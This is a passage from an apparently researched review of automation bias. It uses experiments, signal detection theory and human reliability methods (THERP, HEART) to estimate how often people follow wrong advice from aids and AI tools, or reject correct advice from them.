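Bahner and colleagues (2008) used the same kind of process-control simulation as Manzey's experiments to compare telling people that an aid could fail with letting them experience its failures in training. People who had experienced failures checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's later diagnoses, but even they did not check everything. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to show how much experiencing failures reduced commission errors.

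In the later life-support experiment, a wrong diagnosis misled 2 of 44 students who had seen the aid fail and 9 of 44 who had not, which gives a multiplier of 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.97, so the true benefit could be very large or almost nothing. The failure students had already seen and the one in the test were both wrong diagnoses, so an analyst should not assume that practice at catching bad advice also helps people notice a missing alarm.

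Training in how AI systems work is a newer idea, and the evidence for it is hard to interpret. All the physicians in Qazi's trial had completed a course on AI, yet wrong advice from a language model misled the group that received it. Sánchez fairly cites this as a sign that physicians with AI training remain vulnerable. But because both groups had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

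*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians also have AI training. But better results overall do not establish a lower commission error rate. Training could teach physicians to ask better questions and accept more of the model's good answers, yet leave them just as likely to accept a bad one. To measure its effect on commission errors, a study would need to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups wrong advice.

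### How much credit to give

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey also claim that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The evidence supports the claim about experts well. The claim about training is correct if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students who learned about both errors followed 43% of the wrong directives. It is too strong if it means that training does nothing, because teaching and practice with failures both seem to reduce commission errors, at least among students, although the evidence on teaching still fits the claim for omission errors.

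Analysts often adjust a starting probability by multiplying it by a factor for conditions such as experience. The factors below are judgements based on the experiments above, and the ranges are wide because there is little evidence.

| How the job differs from the experiment | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists instead of trainees or non-specialists | 0.75 (range 0.4 to 1) | No multiplier: use the specialists' own baseline and add the full excess |
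| Novices have learned about both errors | 0.7 (range 0.5 to 0.9) | 1 |
| Professionals have learned about both errors | 1 | 1 |
| People have recently practised catching the aid's wrong advice | 0.5 (range 0.2 to 1) | 1 |
| People have long experience with the aid | 1 | 1 |

The 0.75 for specialists is close to the ratios from the Dratsch and Gaube studies, which had the most participants. It should be nearer 0.4 if the evidence against the advice is plain to anyone with the right training, and nearer 1 if the aid tends to fail on cases that specialists also find hard. Medical students followed 64% of false alerts, and multiplying that by 0.75 gives 48% for experienced doctors, with a range from about 26% to 64%. The 0.5 for practice assumes a smaller benefit than the 0.22 from the life-support experiment, because the 0.22 depends on 11 errors and the caution people gain from practice may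 fade.

For omission errors, the students missed 49% of dangerous prescriptions without software and 78% when the software raised no alert, a difference of 29 points. Suppose experienced doctors miss 30% without software. Adding the same 29 points, they would miss 59% when the software raises no alert. Their lower rate comes entirely from better unaided performance, so the analyst has to measure that performance instead of assuming it from their job title.

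The factors for expertise and training should not be multiplied without evidence that the benefits add up. A specialist who already rejects most of the obviously bad advice has less to gain from a course on rejecting it, so multiplying 0.75 by 0.5 would count some prevented errors twice.

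## Can signal detection theory separate poor judgement from reasonable reliance?

Someone who relies sensibly on a good aid will sometimes follow its wrong advice, which looks the same as careless trust. An analyst can use signal detection theory to tell the two apart by calculating how often the best possible user would err with the same aid and evidence. Even that user may err in most of the cases where the aid is wrong.

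### Sensitivity and criterion

An inspector might examine X-ray images of welds for cracks. Some cracks are faint and some harmless marks look like cracks, so the evidence from cracked and sound welds overlaps. Signal detection theory represents the evidence from each kind of weld as a bell curve, and the two curves have equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the inspector requires before she reports a crack, measured from the midpoint between the curves.

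Both follow from her hit rate (the share of cracks she reports) and her false-alarm rate (the share of sound welds she reports as cracked):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If she reports cracks in 77.3% of the cracked welds and 22.7% of the sound ones, d′ is 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5, and c is 0. If she becomes more cautious about reporting cracks, c rises above 0. She then misses more cracks and raises fewer false alarms, although she can tell cracked welds from sound ones as well as before.

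### How far an aid should move the criterion

Suppose she now has an aid that answers "yes" (crack) or "no" before she looks. In a model from Robinson and Sorkin (1985), the user judges the evidence as before but sets a lower criterion after a "yes" and a higher one after a "no". The best criteria come from Bayes' rule, under which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after "yes" = prior odds × aid's hit rate ÷ aid's false-alarm rate

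odds after "no" = prior odds × aid's miss rate ÷ aid's correct-rejection rate

(The correct-rejection rate is the share of sound welds that the aid passes.) The inspector's own evidence multiplies the odds again. With two bell curves of equal width, evidence at a distance x above the midpoint multiplies them by e raised to the power d′x. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should report a crack whenever the final odds exceed 1. The best criterion is the point where they equal 1:

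best c = −ln(odds after the aid's answer) ÷ d′

Suppose half the welds are cracked and the aid has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The inspector has a d′ of 1.5, and she and the aid judge independently. The odds of a crack are then 9 to 1 when the aid flags a weld and 1 to 9 when it doesn't. Dividing the natural logarithm of 9 (2.20) by her d′ gives 1.46, so her best criterion is −1.46 when the aid flags a weld and +1.46 when it doesn't.

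When the aid gives a false alarm, she will reject it only if her evidence falls below −1.46. The curve for sound welds is centred at −0.75, so 24% of them fall that low, and she wrongly accepts the other 76%. By symmetry, she misses 76% of the cracks that the aid misses. When the aid is right, she errs in 1.3% of cases. Overall, she errs in 0.1 × 76.3% + 0.9 × 1.3% = 8.8% of cases.

| What the inspector does | Errors when the aid is wrong | Errors when the aid is right | Errors overall |
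|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Shifts her criterion half as far as she should | 49.3% | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Shifts it by the best amount | 76.3% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Shifts it twice as far as she should | 98.5% | 0.01% | 9.9% |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |

In this example, the inspector who shifts half as far trusts the aid too little. She makes more errors overall than the best user, and more than she would if she followed the aid blindly. Yet she looks much more careful than the best user if we count only the cases where the aid is wrong.

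Even the best user improves on the aid alone by only 1.2 percentage points. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, conclude more generally that combining a person with an aid often gains little over the better of the two alone.

A high conditional error rate is therefore not enough to show bias, because it also matters how clear the evidence was. The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give the best possible user's error rate for any d′ and any aid. The next table assumes that signals and non-signals are equally common and that the aid misses as often as it gives false alarms.

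| User's d′ | Error rate unaided | Best user's error rate when an aid that is right 90% of the time is wrong | The same, for an aid that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | 7% | 22% | 51% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 20% |

People who follow 60% of an aid's wrong answers may be relying on it too little if they find the task hard, but that rate is hard to defend if they almost never get the task wrong alone. It is harder to judge the airline pilots who all shut down an engine on a false fire message. The other indicators probably gave them clear evidence that there was no fire. But fire warnings in real aircraft may be right far more than 99% of the time, and shutting down a healthy engine is usually less dangerous than leaving a burning one running. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough, which is better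 evidence that they erred.

A risk model must still use the 76% figure, however sensible the inspector's reasons. The comparison with the best user helps in deciding how to respond to that figure, since telling the inspector to trust the aid less would make her less accurate.

### How people compare with the best user

In most experiments that use this standard, people move their criterion too little. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people at an Australian university whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was right.

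Across three experiments with 108 people in the analysis, participants erred about 16% of the time without the aid and 10% with it. Always following the aid would have reduced this to 7%, and using it as well as possible would have reduced it to about 5%.

The best criteria averaged −1.19 after one answer from the aid and +1.19 after the other. Participants' criteria averaged −0.54 and +0.60, about half as far from neutral. When the aid was wrong, someone using the participants' average criteria would err about a third of the time, while someone using the best criteria would err more than half the time. A researcher who measured only overreliance would have concluded that participants handled the aid well.

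In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for how strong its evidence was, and participants seem to have ignored it. They did no better than people who saw only "orange" or "blue". In a later experiment, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, changing how the aid presented its answers did not help either.

Feedback seems to matter more. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students in Tel Aviv sorted faulty products from intact ones by the lengths of bars in a picture. Working alone, they had an average d′ of 1.79. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, they reached 2.48 if they learned after each decision whether it was correct. Without that feedback they reached only 2.00, which was not significantly better than working alone. The best possible d′ was about 2.8. Assuming balanced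 criteria, these figures correspond to error rates of about 19% alone, 16% with the aid but no feedback, 11% with both, and 8% at best. Many workplaces are closer to the condition without feedback.

Other students had an aid that was right only 70% of the time, and their d′ fell to about 1.6, below what they managed alone. Used well, this aid would have raised their d′ to about 2.0, because in the model an independent second opinion helps even if it is less sensitive than one's own. The model therefore doesn't support Wiczorek and Meyer's conclusion that the students should have ignored the aid because it was less sensitive than they were.

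The students who had the weak aid and feedback also shifted their criteria by about the right amount. The average shift was 0.6 after a warning and 0.5 after an all-clear, and the best shift was 0.47. Something else must have lowered their d′. They may have looked less carefully at the bars once the aid had given an answer, or applied their criterion inconsistently. They may also have been tired, since they did the aided trials last.

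People fall furthest short of the best possible performance when an aid could help them most. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, this gap was widest with the most reliable aid and the hardest task. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis by Bartlett, reports nearly ideal use of an aid that was right 60% of the time, but only because the best way to use such a poor aid is to mostly ignore it. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people with a 93% reliable aid performed about as well as if they had settled each disagreement with it by tossing a coin. McCarley reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people combine their judgements more efficiently than a person and an aid do.

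The theory can also describe how well people tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal. A hit is adopting the AI's answer when one's own was wrong, and a false alarm is adopting it when one's own was right. Across their ten datasets those rates were 34% and 20%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6. People could barely tell which advice to take, and they leaned towards rejecting it. At that sensitivity, people who accepted half of the good advice they needed would also accept about a third of the bad advice that could mislead them. If the AI was usually better than they were, their accuracy could rise even as they made more commission errors.

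These experiments find too little reliance, whereas much other research finds too much. The results differ partly because earlier researchers often counted errors only where the aid was wrong, and even the best user does badly in those cases. The tasks also differ. In these experiments, the dots were ambiguous, and participants looked at every image and had nothing else to do. The students in Skitka's study had to notice a needle in a red zone while steering, and a pilot or nurse has even more to attend to.

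### A shifted criterion, lost sensitivity or evidence never seen

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. In signal detection theory, believing the system is better shifts the criterion, which is often reasonable because that belief is often correct. Overlooking signs of an error lowers sensitivity, which never improves a decision.

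The prescribing experiment with medical students gives enough rates to estimate both effects. A hit here is withholding a dangerous medicine, and a false alarm is withholding a safe one.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 50.9% | 7.4% | 1.47 | +0.71 |
| Software gave an alert | 91.7% | 64.3% | 1.02 | −0.88 |
| Software gave no alert | 22.2% | 5.3% | 0.85 | +1.19 |

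The students' criterion shifted a lot after an alert and less after silence, and their sensitivity fell in both cases. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.47 with the same criteria, they would have made commission errors about 56% of the time instead of 64%, and omission errors about 68% of the time instead of 78%. The shifted criterion therefore accounts for about 48 of the 57 percentage points that the faulty software added to commission errors, but only 18 of the 29 points it added to omission errors. This split is rough because pooling students who had different criteria makes sensitivity look lower than it was, and because the safe and dangerous medicines were particular drugs rather than random draws from two bell curves.

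Whether the shift was a mistake depends on what the students could have known. Each medicine got an alert about as often when it was safe as when it was dangerous, so the alerts carried no information and the best shift was zero. But the researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate. If the aid had been right 90% of the time, the best shift would have been about 1.5 in either direction. The students shifted by 1.6 after an alert and 0.5 after silence, so given what they had been told, they did not overtrust the software by much. Their failure to open the drug reference is harder to excuse, because it would have greatly raised their sensitivity.

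The theory describes how people judge the evidence they have, so it can't be used to judge whether they should have looked for more. That question is behind Moray's argument about how often to check a reliable instrument, and it is the more important one for many omission errors. Without an aid, students in Skitka's study missed only 3% of the unannounced events, so the events were clear to almost anyone who looked at the gauges. No plausible shift in criterion would explain why students with the aid missed 41%, so they must have failed to look, or looked without taking in what they saw.

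Hit and false-alarm rates alone often can't distinguish a high criterion from a failure to look. Bartlett and McCarley fitted two models to their data. In one, people shift their criterion too little. In the other, they ignore their own judgement in some share of disagreements and accept the aid's answer. The models fitted almost equally well, but Bartlett and McCarley prefer the criterion model because the other fits only if individuals range evenly from never deferring to always deferring, which they consider unlikely. Skitka's students differed widely in following wrong directives, however, so such a range may not be so unlikely.

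A better test would be to vary the strength of the signal. Suppose the aid also misses some obvious cracks, whose average evidence lies 4 standard deviations above that of a sound weld. An inspector using the best criterion would miss 4% of these, compared with 76% of the ordinary cracks that the aid misses. An inspector who wasn't looking at the images would miss obvious cracks as often as faint ones. An employer could plant a few obvious faults that the aid leaves unflagged. If people miss them, asking them to lower their threshold won't help, and the employer needs to find a way to get them to look at the images.

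An aid can also shift a person's criterion without making them better at the task. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid changed response bias, with no sign of a difference between certified screeners and novices, but sensitivity rose significantly only among the novices. The balance between misses and false alarms can change even when overall accuracy does not. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports similar accuracy across several designs of AI support for analysts assessing suspects, but people required less evidence when the design was built around a recommendation.

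### Where the standard stops working

The worked case assumes that the inspector's and the aid's judgements are independent, but in practice the same faint cracks may be hard for both to detect. If the inspector kept the criteria from the worked case but could tell nothing from the images on which the aid was wrong, she would err on 93% of them instead of 76%. Most of that increase would come from the difficulty of the cases rather than extra trust in the aid. Shared difficulty also lowers the best performance a user can achieve, so an analyst who assumes independence will blame people for falling short of a standard that nobody could reach. The only good way to measure shared difficulty is to have people judge the same cases without the aid.

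The formulas also assume that both bell curves have the same width. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, examined how hit and false-alarm rates change together as people alter their criterion, in laboratory tasks and in several practical fields. The relationship was a straight line when plotted in standard deviations, but its slope varied, whereas equal widths would always give a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.8, moving the criterion by 1.5 standard deviations changes the calculated d′ by 0.3, even though the person's sensitivity is unchanged. Small differences in d′ between aided and unaided work are therefore weak evidence of lost sensitivity, as is part of the drop among the medical students.

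The relative harm of misses and false alarms matters even more when problems are rare. If one weld in 100 is cracked and both errors are equally bad, the best inspector will miss nearly every crack that the aid misses, because the odds of a crack are about 1 in 900 after the aid reports none. If a missed crack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the greater harm exactly offsets the rarity and she again misses 76%. Few organisations state how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss. Without that figure, an observer often can't tell whether someone's criterion is wrong. For example, the lower threshold in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* could be an error or an improvement, depending on how harmful it is to accuse an innocent person compared with overlooking a guilty one.

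A single criterion also makes little sense when there are more than two possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among ten diagnoses. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a more general standard. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information, updates the odds correctly and chooses the answer with the best expected payoff. The appropriate level of reliance is how often that decision-maker would side with the AI when the AI and the person disagree. This standard doesn't assume bell curves and works with any set of payoffs. But the researcher has to know how often each answer is right given everything the person could see, which is feasible in an experiment with thousands of scored cases but rarely possible in a cockpit or a hospital ward.

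## How often do people reject automated alerts that are correct?

Someone who distrusts an aid will follow less of its bad advice but may also reject more of its good advice. The override error rate is the share of correct alerts that people reject.

Hospitals often publish how many alerts their doctors override, but that figure is not an error rate, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. Suppose software raises 100 alerts, 10 of them correct, and doctors override 90. The share of correct alerts they override could be anywhere from 0%, if they accept the 10 correct alerts, to 100%, if they accept 10 wrong ones.

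### Drug alerts

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early research and reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) and found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%.

Poly and colleagues also collected judgements of whether the overrides were appropriate. In most of these studies, pharmacists or doctors checked the prescriber's reason against guidelines and the patient's chart. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but results varied greatly between studies. Two intensive-care studies covered overlapping months of 2016. Reviewers judged 0% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate in one and 82% in the other. The reviewers' standards or the alerts must have differed.

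Overrides of allergy alerts were more consistently appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely. Poly and colleagues report that 63.4% to 100% of these overrides were appropriate, but 63.4% appears in their table only as an override rate. The lowest appropriateness rate the table gives for allergy alerts is 83%.

Doctors can reject a large share of correct alerts even when most of their overrides are appropriate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* describes a study of 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units, in which reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. According to Poly and colleagues, doctors in what appears to be the same study overrode 88.5% of all alerts. For every 100 alerts, then, doctors inappropriately overrode about 16 and accepted 11 or 12. If all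 the accepted alerts were correct and every appropriate override rejected a wrong alert, the doctors rejected 59% of the correct alerts.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied drug-interaction alerts in American primary care. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68%) appropriate, so the same calculation gives 32%. But the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent their colleagues.

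Both estimates could be too high or too low. If doctors accepted some wrong alerts, there were fewer correct ones than the calculation assumes, and the true rate is higher. But doctors often override an alert with the reason "will monitor", meaning that they will prescribe the drug and watch for the problem. This may be a sensible response to a correct alert, and the true rate would be lower if such overrides were not counted as rejections.

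Reviewers can avoid some of this guesswork by judging accepted alerts too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) did this for 382 hospital alerts, 200 overridden and 182 accepted. Only 28 of the 382 (7%) were clinically relevant. The researchers classed 13 alerts as successful, which suggests that doctors responded badly to the other 15 relevant ones, or 54%. With so few relevant alerts, the true rate could be from about 35% to 70%. The rate for all the hospital's alerts may be quite different, because the researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and decided how many overridden and accepted alerts to include.

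Newer hospital data help explain why doctors override alerts, but they don't show how often doctors were wrong to do so, because the individual overrides weren't judged. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, but 4% for other patients. They may have reasoned correctly that a drug the patient had tolerated was safe, or they may have renewed old prescriptions out of habit.

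The design of an alert also affects how often doctors follow it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings, and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The three types of alert covered different problems, so the difference can't be due to format alone.

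### Radiologists and correct AI findings

Radiologists rejected a much smaller share of correct AI findings in an experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 2026). Four radiologists each read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The first reader was an AI in about half the readings and another radiologist in the rest.

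The second readers dismissed 13 correct findings, all from the AI. The first readers, AI and radiologists together, made 316 correct findings. Because the two found similar shares of the cancers, the AI probably made about 158 of those findings, so the second readers dismissed about 8% of the AI's correct findings.

Prejudice against AI can't explain all 13 dismissals, because in six of them the second reader did not know whether the first reader was an AI. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. In some cases it marked a real cancer in one breast and harmless tissue in the other, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. The second readers also overturned about half of all false findings, and were more likely to correct a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a radiologist.

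The 8% may be too low for routine screening, where marks are less credible because far fewer women have cancer.

People who disagree with an AI are often right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a study of children with a brittle-bone disease, most of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. In seven of the other ten, most radiologists reported a fracture where there was none, and in only three they missed a fracture that the AI had found. These counts don't show how often radiologists wrongly override the AI, because they leave out cases in which only a few radiologists rejected a correct finding.

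### How false alarms and misses affect trust

Distinguishing compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (not acting when it is silent) helps explain when people reject correct alerts. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that compliance and reliance are separate dimensions of trust. An override error is a failure to comply with a true alarm.

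An ideal user's compliance with alarms would depend only on how often the alarms are true, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence means that all is well. If people behaved this way, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

The gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, later published as a journal article in 2007, supports only half of this prediction.

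| Aid | True alarms that students rejected | Average response time to true alarms | Failures reported when the aid was correctly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4% | 0.41 s | 7% |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 7% | 1.69 s | 8% |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 0% | 0.37 s | 18% |

Misses reduced reliance but not compliance, as predicted, but false alarms reduced both. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded more slowly to true alarms. They also steered less accurately than students with the perfect aid before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they were watching the gauge while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure.

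One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and damage trust in the whole system. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red or green light showed the aid's result. The students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so the aid's false alarms and misses were equally visible. The share of green lights that were correct did not affect compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red lights were correct, the students did not rely on the green ones, even though 90% of those were correct.

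The asymmetry therefore can't be due only to false alarms being more noticeable. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the aid makes them less willing to accept an all-clear. However, Jackson and colleagues also made both errors equally noticeable in a drone experiment, and found that false alarms mainly reduced compliance while misses mainly reduced reliance. Whether the two kinds of trust are separate may depend on the task.

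### Do frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In the clearest example so far, the simulated drone flights, busy student pilots failed to act in time on nearly half of the correct alerts from an aid that had raised only three false alarms. Yet the students in the gauge experiment accepted 93% of true alarms despite 32 false ones. They checked the gauge first, which took about a second, whereas the drone pilots were slow even to look at theirs. False alarms may therefore lead people to miss emergencies in some jobs, even if they cause only a harmless delay in others.

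Evidence from working air traffic controllers mostly counts against the cry-wolf effect. Controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) covers 607 of these alerts at American facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts for aircraft en route and 44% of those for aircraft near airports. None of the unanswered alerts ended in an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. But with roughly 300 unanswered alerts, the true share that lead to such an error could be as high as about 1%.

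Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that they gave controllers no useful information. That range matches the share of alerts that controllers either did not respond to or had already acted on. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives lower estimates of 62% and 44%, which are the shares of alerts that received no response. Neither method can detect an override error, because both would count an alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance.

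Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to decide which of 497 alerts at five facilities were true, and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to leave them unanswered, though a comparison of five facilities could miss a modest effect. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar and often act before the alert, so someone who ignores the alert may still be managing the conflict. That may not be true of a nurse or pilot who needs the alarm to notice the problem.

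The evidence on pilots is limited because the drone flights and the traffic-alert experiment both used students. Frequent false alarms on the traffic display lowered compliance but improved judgement, so lower compliance does not always mean more override errors. These results also don't apply well to a cockpit fire warning that is almost never false, because pilots have little reason to doubt it.

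### Distrust after seeing an algorithm fail

People may also abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Participants chose which forecaster to use rather than responding to individual alerts, so these experiments don't measure how often people reject correct alerts.

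Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see mistakes.

But people don't always lose trust in a failing aid. Meyer found that students kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout his experiment, although they partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were. People also can't lose trust over mistakes they never discover, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment seem not to have noticed the AI getting worse. An analyst should therefore ask whether users found out about an aid's past failures before raising an override rate because of them.

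### When fewer commission errors mean more errors overall

Making people more sceptical of an aid can reduce commission errors and still do harm, because most aids give far more correct advice than wrong advice. Suppose an aid makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. If people follow 40% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones, they make 40 commission errors and 45 override errors, or 85 in total.

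Their employer then warns them not to trust the aid too much. The warning halves the commission error rate to 20% and doubles the override error rate to 10%. People now make 20 commission errors and 90 override errors, or 110 in total. If the employer tests the warning only on cases where the aid is wrong, the warning will look successful because the test leaves out override errors.

For any measure that halves one rate and doubles the other, total errors rise if, using the original rates:

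override error rate × share of advice that is right > ½ × commission error rate × share of advice that is wrong

With the rates in this example, the measure breaks even when the aid is right 80% of the time.

| Aid is right | Commission errors prevented per 1,000 | Override errors added per 1,000 | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 35 | −25 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 45 | +25 |
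| 98% | 4 | 49 | +45 |

For an aid that issues alerts only when it detects a problem, the effect depends on the share of alerts that are true, which was 18 of 67 for the hospital software that checked 1,000 orders. If doctors followed 64% of the false alerts and overrode 8.3% of the true ones, as students did in a study by Lyell and colleagues, the same measure would prevent about 16 commission errors and add 1.5 override errors. Total errors would fall, but more dangerous prescriptions would get through. The hospital would be worse off if giving a patient a dangerous drug was more than about 11 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

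In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that made people think first lowered the error rate by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and raised it by about 5 points when the AI was right. With changes of that size, the designs would increase total errors if the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, and the AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time. The 5-point rise could be due to chance, so the 79% threshold is uncertain.

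This trade-off is hard to avoid if a measure only makes people more or less willing to accept advice. A measure that helps people recognise wrong advice could reduce both errors. For example, a drug-interaction alert that showed the patient's latest blood test could give a doctor reason to reject a false warning or accept a true one.

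## How do observed rates compare with the standard values for checking errors?

Analysts often take the probability of a failed check from a handbook. The handbook values for routine checks are mostly 20% or lower, while failure rates are often 40% or higher when people use an aid that is wrong. The aid causes much of that gap. But trained nuclear operators also leave most of their own errors uncorrected, so the handbook values may be too low even for ordinary checks.

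### THERP's values for a checker

Sandia National Labs' handbook, by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst breaks a job into small steps, finds the closest match for each step in the handbook's tables, and reads off a nominal value, the starting probability before any adjustment for conditions. One table covers people who check someone else's work. These are the values that later authors usually quote from it:

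| Type of check | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check, using written materials | 0.1 |
| Routine check, without written materials | 0.2 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active involvement, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by a second checker, or by the reader in a two-person team | 0.5 |

Anyone using these figures in a risk model should first check them against the 1983 edition, partly because Sandia National Labs also issued a 1980 draft whose values may differ.

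Each value has an uncertainty factor of 5, so the analyst divides and multiplies it by 5 to get a plausible range. For a value of 0.1, the range is 0.02 to 0.5.

### HEART, and one estimate worked through

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) needs less detail. Jerry Williams proposed it in the mid-1980s for use in any industry. The analyst chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal value, and then adjusts for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies:

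HEP = nominal value × product of [(multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

If the result exceeds 1, the analyst uses 1.

Suppose an automated aid in a control room names the wrong fault. To catch the mistake, the operator has to open a few readings and notice that they contradict the diagnosis. The analyst decides that this is a routine, highly practised task, with a nominal value of 0.02. Two conditions apply. The operator has never seen the aid make a mistake, so the situation is unfamiliar, and other duties are a distraction. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give maximum multipliers of 17 for unfamiliarity and 4 for distraction. If the analyst judges that a fifth of the first effect and half of the second apply, the calculation is:

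unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 4.2

distraction: (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5

HEP = 0.02 × 4.2 × 2.5 = 0.21

The operator would therefore accept the wrong diagnosis 21% of the time. That is close to the 20% in one of Manzey's life-support experiments, though the rate in the other was 43%.

That agreement is weak evidence because the estimate depends heavily on the chosen proportions. Halving both lowers it to 9%, and applying the full effect of unfamiliarity raises it to 85%. The choice of task type matters even more. The next table applies the same two adjustments, a combined factor of 10.5, to all nine types. The nominal values are again the commonly quoted ones, which an analyst should check in Williams's publications.

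| HEART task type | Nominal value | After the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 100% |
| Changing or restoring a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 100% |
| Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 100% |
| Fairly simple task, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 95% |
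| Routine, highly practised, quick task that needs little skill | 0.02 | 21% |
| Changing or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 3% |
| Completely familiar, well-designed, highly practised task | 0.0004 | 0.4% |
| Responding correctly to a system command, with an automated supervisory system that accurately interprets the system's state | 0.00002 | 0.02% |
| None of the above | 0.03 | 32% |

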